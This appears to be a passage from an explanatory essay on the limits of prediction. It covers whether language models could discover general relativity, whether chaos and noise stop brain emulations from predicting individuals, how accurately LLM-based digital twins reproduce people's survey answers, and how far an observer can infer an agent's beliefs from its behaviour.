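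The spaceship explanation is closely related to general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that within a small region, acceleration and gravity have the same effects. An agent could therefore have a central idea of his theory after watching a few things fall. But to tell a planet from a rocket, it would have to detect gravity changing from place to place, a difference of 0.00005 of a pixel over this fall.

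### Whether a machine could have invented relativity

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity to argue that current large language models could not invent such a theory. Before 1915, Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known exception was Mercury's orbit, which turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicts, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but that it would need a simulator to find those assumptions itself, one in which it could intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable.

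This history partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein found general relativity before most of the evidence for it existed. Astronomers did not measure the Sun's bending of starlight, which is about 0.0005 degrees, until after he had published. But Einstein had far more to work with than three frames, including the results of experiments on light and electricity, and measurements showing to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. He also checked his work against Mercury's orbit, which he knew by the summer of 1915 that his draft theory got wrong and which his new equations got right that November. Zahavy did not test a model, and a single discovery is weak evidence about what a class of systems can never do.

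A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. As far as its makers knew, it was the largest model of this kind in April 2026. Researchers cannot use it to answer Hassabis's question, because general relativity was well known by 1931.

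Talkie can still be tested on later inventions, such as computer programming. Levine and colleagues showed it some short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For one problem, they gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but it is far from inventing a theory of gravity. Larger models did better, though the improvement was slow.

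Later knowledge also leaked into the training data, because some documents had the wrong date or contained a modern introduction or footnote. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The full version picked up details of the Second World War and the United Nations, even though Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms. They also used a modern model to grade its answers during training, which they admit influenced its behaviour. Such a leak would be a serious problem in a test of relativity, because a few sentences from a modern textbook could give away the main idea.

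Michael Hla has trained a model on text from before 1900, early enough to test both special and general relativity. If such a model produced Einstein's equations and its training data contained no later text, that would be strong evidence that the equations could be found from what people already knew. Failure would be much weaker evidence against this, because these models are small and weak by current standards. Talkie's makers expected only its successor to match GPT-3, a model from 2020. Neither outcome would settle the claim about the apple, because these models learn from centuries of human observations and experiments.

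A proposal called the Einstein Test would give the machine a more active role. A committee would choose a past breakthrough and assemble everything known before it, such as the physics of 1904. The machine could then request experiments, and a team of experts would supply the results of any that were possible at the time. If an experiment was impossible then, the machine could design another approach for the team to carry out. To pass, the machine would have to produce a theory at least as good as the historical one. The test's designers acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the data would be hard, and that the instructions might hint at the answer. Choosing the problem for the machine also helps it, since part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that gravity needed a new theory.

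### Choosing what to observe

The Einstein Test lets the machine request experiments because some observations are far more informative than others. An observation provides no information about which theory is right if every remaining theory predicts the same result, and one bit if half of them predict one result and half another. An agent with 1,000 equally likely theories could therefore find the right one with about ten yes-or-no experiments, as long as each divided the remaining theories in half.

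Isaac Newton could test how gravity weakens with distance without a better view of the apple, by comparing it with the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller, as expected if gravity is proportional to 1/r². Under the same law, gravity changes by only 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall.

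titotal uses Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment to show how much special equipment it takes to measure the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects. Cavendish hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed 160 kg balls nearby. Each of these pulls 1,600 times as hard as a 0.1 kg apple would at the same distance. The Earth pulls the small balls straight down, which does not turn the rod, so even a very weak sideways pull can twist the wire measurably. An enclosure kept out the wind. Cavendish had increased the effect he wanted to measure and removed most of the effects that would hide it, which nobody can do by studying a finished video more carefully.

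Greater intelligence would help an agent choose such experiments and learn more from each one, though the agent would still have to wait for the results. In Yudkowsky's story, the people on Earth also learn from experiments, eventually reading the aliens' physics papers and learning far more from the experiments in them than the aliens had.

Even a falling object can reveal how gravity changes with height in a suitably designed experiment. An agent could distinguish this change from air resistance by dropping a steel ball beside the apple, since air resistance slows the denser ball much less while the change in gravity affects both equally. Modern gravimeters avoid air resistance by dropping a mirror in a vacuum and tracking it with a laser. They measure gravity to within a few parts in a billion, about a hundred times the precision needed to detect the change over one metre.

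## Whether a detailed copy of a brain would predict its owner

A complete brain scan would be the most thorough measurement anyone could make of a person. A computer could in principle use the scan to simulate what that brain does next, which researchers call whole-brain emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers disagree about how much detail an emulation would need and how long it would keep behaving like the original.

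### How fine the detail has to be

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, it may trigger the release of chemicals that make the other neuron more or less likely to spike. Proteins and other molecules inside each neuron are in constant random motion. Anyone emulating a brain has to choose a level of detail and replace everything finer with an average, which works only if the finer detail averages out.

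Engineers design computer chips so that a slightly high or low voltage still counts as a 0 or a 1, and tiny disturbances disappear at the next step. In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that the brain has no level of organization at which such disturbances always disappear. A spike is all-or-nothing, like a bit, but when a neuron is close to its firing threshold, a tiny disturbance can determine whether it fires.

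AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. They range from 10¹¹ operations per second, a figure von Neumann gave in 1958, to 10⁴³. Most of this range comes from disagreement about how detailed the simulation must be.

| What the simulation includes | Operations a second |
| --- | --- |
| Each spike arriving at each synapse | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
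| More complicated behaviour within each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and the neuron's fine branches | about 10²¹ |
| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

JUPITER, the German supercomputer, performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for the first row and part of the second. The last row would need 10²⁵ times as much. To reach that speed, Lloyd's imagined computer, which stores a bit on every atomic nucleus and performs 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, would have to weigh at least a tonne. In an informal poll that AI Impacts cites, most neuroscientists put the requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second.

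The extra computing power would help predict a particular brain only if the simulation also started with the right molecules in the right places, and nobody knows how to measure those in a living brain. The alternative is to simulate the neurons and use random numbers for the molecules' effects. Whether that would predict the brain well enough depends on how much the brain magnifies small differences.

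### Where researchers have found chaos

Single neurons can be chaotic. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the squid's giant nerve fibre produce steady, repeating or chaotic activity, depending on the conditions. AI Impacts, drawing largely on Korn and Faure's 2003 review *Is there chaos in the brain?*, reports that experiments show similar behaviour. Some of the experiments used electrical or chemical stimulation very different from what happens in an animal, but others found chaos under more natural conditions.

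Small networks of neurons can switch between order and chaos. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people fewer than 9 times a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smells is normally chaotic but settles into a repeating pattern when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

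The evidence for chaos is weaker for the whole brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the combined voltage of millions of neurons, usually through electrodes on the scalp. To look for chaos in an EEG, researchers estimate its dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe how it changes. A low dimension suggests that the signal comes from a few simple rules rather than pure noise, whose dimension has no limit. *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy* (Babloyantz and Destexhe, 1986) reported a dimension of about 2 during a seizure and about 4 in deep sleep.

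Later work cast doubt on both kinds of result. Theiler and Rapp reanalysed recordings from healthy people that had seemed to have a low dimension, and concluded that this was probably an artefact of sampling the voltage so often that neighbouring readings were almost the same (*Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*). Theiler tested one seizure recording by cutting it into separate waves and shuffling them (*On the Evidence for Low-Dimensional Chaos in an Epileptic Electroencephalogram*). If one wave determined the next, shuffling should have destroyed the pattern. Pijn, Velis and colleagues (1997) report that Theiler's results for real and randomised signals hardly differed (*Nonlinear Dynamics of Epileptic Seizures on Basis of Intracranial EEG Recordings*). Their own recordings, from electrodes inside a patient's skull,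 showed a low dimension in many phases of a seizure but not in all.

AI Impacts overstates the evidence when it describes seizures as clearly chaotic, but it acknowledges the dispute over whether normal brain activity is chaotic. It correctly points out that noise would also be a barrier to prediction. Measuring the starting state more precisely extends a forecast of a chaotic system, but it cannot make future noise predictable.

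### What a billionfold better measurement would buy

During a seizure, AI Impacts says, uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, though it cites no measurement for this figure. Each doubling uses up one bit of the initial information. A measurement a billion times more precise supplies about 30 extra bits, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. By the formula used for pinball, it would extend the forecast by

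30 bits × 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per bit = 9 to 15 seconds

Published measurements differ. In *Phase Space Topography and the Lyapunov Exponent of Electrocorticograms in Partial Seizures* (1990), Iasemidis, Sackellares and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of one patient's brain. At one electrode, they measured a loss of 0.98 bits a second during a seizure and 7.56 bits a second nearly two minutes before it. At these rates, the same billionfold improvement would add about 31 seconds of prediction during the seizure but only 4 seconds beforehand. Brain activity is more orderly during a seizure, and so easier to forecast, because huge numbers of neurons fire together.

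These figures are reliable to a rough order of magnitude at best. *Inability of Lyapunov exponents to predict epileptic seizures* (2003) shows that noise and short recordings can seriously distort such estimates. The forecasts would also be of the voltage at an electrode, not of what the patient will say.

### Whether a perfect copy would last a second

AI Impacts concludes that even a copy of a brain "made as accurately as is physically possible" would stop matching the original within a second, because uncertainty in chaotic brain activity typically grows by one bit in less than a second. But that is the time needed to lose only one bit of precision, and a good copy starts with many bits. A pinball player loses more than two bits at each bounce but can still predict twelve bounces with a precise enough measurement. If measurement were the only problem, a copy accurate to one part in a billion,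 or about 30 bits, would match the original for about 30 times as long as AI Impacts claims.

Besides the difficulty of measuring a brain, there is the problem that it keeps producing new noise. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of this noise in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. In real synapses, a spike often arrives without releasing any chemical, and the researchers used random numbers to reproduce this. They saved the simulation's complete state, then restarted from it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could detect no trace of the shared start.

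The two runs started from identical states, so a better scan could not have kept them together. When Nolte and colleagues fixed the random numbers and added a single spike to one run, the runs still drifted apart completely, though more slowly. The circuit is therefore chaotic even without noise, but noise causes most of the divergence in practice. The result comes from a model, but the random behavior of its synapses is based on laboratory measurements, and a version with about 220,000 neurons gave nearly the same result.

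An experiment on living rats also suggests that the cortex magnifies small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes two steps later. Other neurons suppress activity and soon stop this growth, but by then the pattern of spikes is different.

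AI Impacts is therefore right that a copy's neural spikes would soon stop matching its owner's, possibly in less than a second. But that mismatch is poor evidence for the stronger claim about behaviour.

### When different spikes lead to the same choice

London and colleagues took their result to mean that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates rather than the exact timing of individual spikes. They estimate that the magnified disturbances randomly shift a neuron's voltage by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, which would make precise timing hard to use. Firing rates can still be steady when averaged over many neurons. Suppose a neuron fires four times on average in some interval, with a typical random variation of two spikes, or 50%. If 10,000 such neurons vary independently, their total is about 40,000 spikes, with a typical variation of 200, or 0.5%. The noise averages out less if the neurons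 tend to vary together.

Sensory input can also make individual neurons reliable. When Nolte and colleagues fed signals recorded from a rat whose whiskers were being moved into their simulation, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. The overall pattern of activity looked nearly identical between runs, even though most voltages had diverged. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports similar reliability in living mice feeling objects with their whiskers. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. For example, a neuron that averages 1.5 spikes per touch varies least if it always fires one or two, since it cannot fire half a spike.

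Much human behaviour is more stable than this. A woman asked for her name gives the same answer every time, though her neurons never fire in the same pattern twice. People with transient global amnesia, who cannot form new memories for some hours, often keep asking the same few questions in nearly the same words. Their brains return to roughly the same situation every few minutes, and the noise in between usually doesn't change what they ask.

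In a simple model, the weaker a man's preference, the more often noise would make him and his copy choose differently. Suppose he prefers coffee to tea, and his brain adds random noise to the comparison each time he chooses. If the preference is three times the typical size of the noise, he and his copy will make the same choice 99.7% of the time. If it is twice the noise, they will agree 96% of the time, and if it equals the noise, 73%. If he has no preference, they will agree half the time.

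If the man and his copy each make ten choices a day and have a 96% chance of agreeing on each one, the chance that they agree on all of them is about 66% for one day and 6% for a week. Some disagreements will have no further effect, but others will lead the two to different places and conversations, after which they no longer receive the same input. The copy might still predict for years that the man will speak English, drink coffee and avoid his brother, but it would probably fail within days to predict where he has lunch. A claim that a copy stays accurate for a second, or for a year, therefore means little unless it specifies which behaviour is being predicted.

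### A typical copy and an identical one

AI Impacts also argues that chaos makes emulation itself harder, because the simulation must include proteins if the fine detail does not average out at the level of neurons, and atoms if proteins magnify still smaller disturbances. In the worst case, it would need quantum mechanics. AI Impacts cites birds that seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in their eyes, though it knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. It also suspects that chaos is useful to the brain, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it.

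Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if a brain uses chaos for anything, a random-number generator would work just as well. A chaotic process has no predictable effects beyond those of random numbers, so a brain cannot depend on the particular values it produces. For example, a hare that zigzags to escape a fox benefits because the fox can't guess the next turn, and it would benefit just as much if the turns came from dice instead of magnified molecular noise. Byrnes accepts that nobody could forecast a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, and thinks nobody should have expected to.

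His reply distinguishes two kinds of copy. An identical copy would do exactly what its owner does, but noise makes this impossible for more than a very short time. A typical copy would have the same memories, habits and skills as its owner and make the same choices with the same probabilities, so it would do what the owner might equally well have done. It needs random numbers with the right statistics, which is how Nolte and colleagues model synapses, not the position of every molecule. The worst-case figure of 10⁴³ operations a second is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a typical copy would need.

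A typical copy could still be very useful for prediction. Someone could run it a thousand times from the same moment and count the results, as in an ensemble weather forecast. If the copy accepts a job offer in 700 runs, the best forecast is a 70% chance that its owner will accept. AI Impacts compares emulations with weather models, which it says do worse than historical averages beyond their forecast horizon. That is true of a single run, but averaging many runs of a good model avoids most of the problem, because the runs spread out as the forecast becomes uncertain.

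AI Impacts has a better objection, which is that the probabilities themselves may change unpredictably. A brain can switch suddenly from one pattern of activity to another, as it does in a seizure, and a copy might be accurate about each pattern but wrong about when the switch happens. Running the copy enough times would cover both possibilities if it got the probability of a switch right. If that probability were wrong, the copy's predictions would be misleading however many times it was run.

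### How well models predict real nervous systems

Scientists have the most complete information about *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons whose connections have been known since 1986. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote that nobody had yet made a simulation that behaves like the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes simulations that combine the worm's neurons, body and surroundings and reproduce its basic behaviours. This is a step towards simulating a typical worm, but it does not show that the simulations can predict what a particular worm will do next.

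A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs the strength of each connection and how it changes with the animal's condition, and the diagram gives only a rough idea of these. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

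In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, gave a neural network the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement. Its simulated neurons' responses agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. These successes with very simple neurons suggest that some functions do not depend on finer detail. But the models show how flies in general respond to sugar or movement, and they do not forecast an individual fly's behaviour.

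Researchers have come closer to forecasting an individual brain in zebrafish. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can record nearly all its neurons at once while the larva watches moving patterns. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test built from a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one larva. A model is given a stretch of past activity and has to predict each neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. Most models receive a separate list of numbers for each neuron, but *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) reports better forecasts from a network that works directly on the three-dimensional video, which preserves the neurons' positions.

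The forecasts cover far more time than the 20 milliseconds in which the activity of Nolte's simulated neurons diverged, but they are much coarser. The microscope takes about one picture a second and records a slow glow that follows a neuron's firing, so a model could do well on this test without predicting individual spikes. Part of the activity is also a response to patterns the larva sees on a screen, and that part is as predictable as the patterns are.

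Models of the mouse visual cortex usually have the easier task of predicting how neurons respond to a video that the models also receive. In a 2023 competition called Sensorium, the best model's predictions had a correlation of just under 0.3 with neurons' responses on single viewings, which means they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Neurons respond differently each time the same video is shown, and a model cannot predict those differences from the video alone, so models score considerably higher against the average of several viewings. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model, trained on recordings from several mice, that could be adapted to a new mouse with relatively little data. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots.

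Extra data seems to help these models more than extra computing power does. In OmniMouse, a 2026 project that trained models on recordings from more than 70 mice, accuracy kept improving with more recordings, while the benefit of larger models levelled off. A superintelligence could probably learn more from the same recordings, but it would also need better ones.

Scientists cannot record a whole human brain neuron by neuron. The zebrafish larva is still the only vertebrate in which they can. Electrodes in a patient's brain pick up at most a few thousand of its roughly 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes human-scale simulations as tests of feasibility. To map the connections between neurons, researchers have to preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. These images may one day be detailed enough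 to build a copy, but the owner would already be dead, so the copy could not be used to predict what they will do.

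## How well digital twins predict a person's answers

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to answer or act as that person would. No instrument can record a living human brain neuron by neuron, but a researcher can learn a lot about someone by asking questions. Most twins today combine a few hours of the person's answers with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Companies already sell panels of these twins to market researchers.

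### How researchers build and score a twin

Researchers can usually build a twin without any extra training of the language model. They put the person's earlier answers into the model's prompt, the text it receives before a question, and instruct it to reply as that person would. They then ask it other questions the person has answered, leaving those answers out of the prompt.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, describe a public dataset for building and testing twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, which took about two and a half hours in total. Two to four weeks after first answering them, the participants answered 88 of the questions again. These came from classic experiments on decision-making and a set of shopping choices. The researchers built the twins from the other answers and had them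 predict these 88, scoring each prediction by how far it missed:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between predicted and actual answer) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that predicts 6 when the person said 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged about 72%. When participants answered the same questions again, their new answers averaged about 82% when scored the same way against their first ones.

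This second figure is the test-retest ceiling. People change their minds, misread questions and pick answers almost at random when they have no firm opinion, so a twin shouldn't be expected to match every answer. Researchers therefore often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. For Twin-2K-500, this normalised accuracy is about 88%.

A digital twin could exceed the test-retest ceiling. Suppose a woman says yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the others. Her answers on two different days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy above 1.

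Normalised accuracy also looks high partly because random guesses do well. In Twin-2K-500, they score 59%, which is 72% of the ceiling set by participants' own consistency. The twins' accuracy was only a little over halfway from random guessing to that ceiling.

### How much an interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins from interviews as well as surveys. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also filled in questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, they answered the test questions again.

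An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported a normalised accuracy of 0.86 on the General Social Survey for twins that used both the interview and the survey answers. Twins that used only demographic facts, such as age, sex and race, already scored 0.74. The additional information therefore closed

(0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 46%

of the gap between a demographic profile and the person's own consistency. That is a real improvement, but "86% as accurate as the person" makes it sound much larger.

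The current version uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its twins do better, closing about 65% of the same gap. The table measures progress from a simpler baseline, which predicts the most common answer to each question.

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
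| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic facts help surprisingly little. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics predicts their answers barely better than knowing nothing about them.

Interviews improve predictions partly because some of the questions are close to what the person has already said. Park and colleagues removed questions that repeated each other or the interview, but they estimate that participants still gave the answer to about one question in ten during the interview. For about four in ten more, the interview contains evidence the model can reason from. For example, if a participant mentions studying full time, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

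A short conversation captures much of the useful information. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth provided about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

The interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant was off by 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when repeated. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when incentives change.

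### Testing twins on new questions

In a much larger test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with 1,784 of the original Twin-2K-500 participants on subjects their twins had not covered, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They registered their main measures in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also put the same questions to the participants' twins and to versions of the language model that had less information.

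| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with random guesses instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None ("empty persona") | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over the empty persona, and the 0.2-point difference between the full answers and demographics could be chance. The correlation improved more, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Even after the best possible rescaling, predictions with that correlation would reduce the typical error about an individual by only 2%.

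Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers, including less variation than in the real answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also stereotyped, being much closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the actual people. The twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. Their answers also showed ideological biases, such as more trust in other people and more acceptance of technology.

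The fifth distortion is that twins answer more rationally and accurately than people do. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. They also asked whether participants would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to prevent a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. A model that has learned the right answer, or the most defensible one, may be unable to reproduce a person's ignorance or reluctance.

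Some of these distortions may shrink with better data and models. Park and colleagues found that their demographic twins agreed with a generic, uninformed twin 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic twin 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. They also roughly halved several statistical distortions, such as the lack of variation, but were still too rational in the economic games.

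The two projects used different questions and different models. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, which the interviews also covered, while many of the 19 studies put people in unfamiliar situations. The choice of language model probably explains less of the difference in results than the questions do. Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none exceeded the correlation of 0.232 that they got from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

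### Accurate answers that do not tell people apart

Predictions can have high accuracy but weak correlation with people's actual answers because most people answer similarly. Suppose ten people rate a product from 1 to 7. One person gives it 3, two give it 4, four give it 5, two give it 6 and one gives it 7. A forecaster who predicts 5 for everybody misses by 0.8 on average and has an accuracy of 87%, but can't tell who likes the product more.

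Correlation can also improve with little or no change in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A demographic twin might predict 3 for both, while the full twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the accuracy is the same, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. On a real outcome of this kind, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

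The results also depend on what researchers correlate. Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people for one question, which measures how well the twins tell people apart. They note that Park's team instead calculated correlations across questions for one person, which gives much higher figures. Most people agree more with some statements than with others, and a model can predict that shared pattern without knowing anything about the individual.

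Park and colleagues' demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but the twins' average error was 0.65 points, no better than predicting the average score for everybody. The correlation can be high because most people score higher on some traits than others. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, for example, the average was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A twin that gets this order right can correlate well with a person's scores even if it would give another person the same scores.

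*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for research that replaces people with twins. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants in each group of an experiment would leave the group averages unchanged but remove any information about individuals. After reconstructing 12 behavioural studies, the team found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Such twins cannot reliably reduce the number of people a study needs, because knowing the average does little to fill in individual people's missing answers.

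### What more data or a better model would add

Twins can track differences between people much better when the questions are on subjects close to the twins' data. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a German survey that has followed the same households for decades. They tested the twins on 183 questions left out of the prompts. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation in the mega-study. The questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, which probably made them easier than questions about new situations.

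Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied how many survey questions the models received, adding them in order of how much people's answers differed. Accuracy and correlation both rose, but the last quarter of the questions added little. Letting the models reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Toubia and colleagues tried over a dozen ways of building their twins, including reasoning and more powerful models, and nearly all were between 68% and 72% accurate.

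Predicting a person's later answers is a harder test. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 and asked the models to predict the same people's answers to the panel's regular questions in 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly without any personal information, and 53.1% with a summary of the person and their most relevant earlier answers. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers. When the researchers sorted people into groups by their answers, most versions of the twins reproduced the groups no better than chance.

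What people write online seems to be less useful for predicting their answers than what they say when asked directly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave models a person's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. Predictions based on the posts were not consistently better than predictions based on general assumptions about how people answer, and longer extracts did not systematically reduce the error. Predictions were worst for people with unusually high or low scores. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are old by 2026 standards. But when GPT-4 had the personality scores themselves, it could often produce suitable answers, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring personality from the posts.

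To test how well the 500 answers in Twin-2K-500 could predict answers to new questions, Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program for each new question, using other participants' answers to it. Even after training on 650 people, the correlation between the program's predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as the program did after training on 180 people, which is impressive because they had not been given anyone's answers to the question.

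This result suggests that a much better twin would need different information about the person as well as a better model. It doesn't set a firm limit, because a superintelligence might find patterns that a program trained on 650 people can miss. A superintelligence could also choose what to ask the person next.

### From one setting to another

A person's record may also fit several explanations that lead to different predictions in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can predict in such a case. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it believes is best, and that it has learned the true effects of each action in the setting where the observer watches it. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results, but not its beliefs about how the world works.

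Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. With simple labels for the outcomes, the record looks like this:

| Treatment | Good blood pressure, recovers | Good blood pressure, does not recover | Poor blood pressure, recovers | Poor blood pressure, does not recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

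Now suppose the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The record shows how the treatments work for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure. The observer does not know what the AI expects for the other 60% once their blood pressure improves. The AI might expect treatment B to succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment A in 20% to 80%. B's expected advantage over A could therefore be from −40 to +80 percentage points.

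The AI might believe that B would help 80% of patients and A 20%, or that A would help 80% and B 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit the record perfectly, but they lead to opposite choices. Neither a longer record from the same setting nor more computing power would show which set the AI holds.

The uncertainty shrinks if the new condition was already common. If 95% of patients in the record had good blood pressure, the range would be 10 points wide instead of 120, and the observer could often rule out one treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. When their criterion isn't met, the agent could make any of the choices and still hold beliefs that fit everything seen so far.

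These exact bounds do not apply to people, who often fail to choose what they think is best and can be wrong about the effects of their actions even in familiar settings. Without those assumptions, an observer who relied only on behaviour would generally know less. The basic difficulty is the same for people, since a bank clerk who has never stolen under close supervision may be honest or may be afraid of getting caught. The clerk's behaviour during an unsupervised week might show which, even if another ten years of supervision would not.

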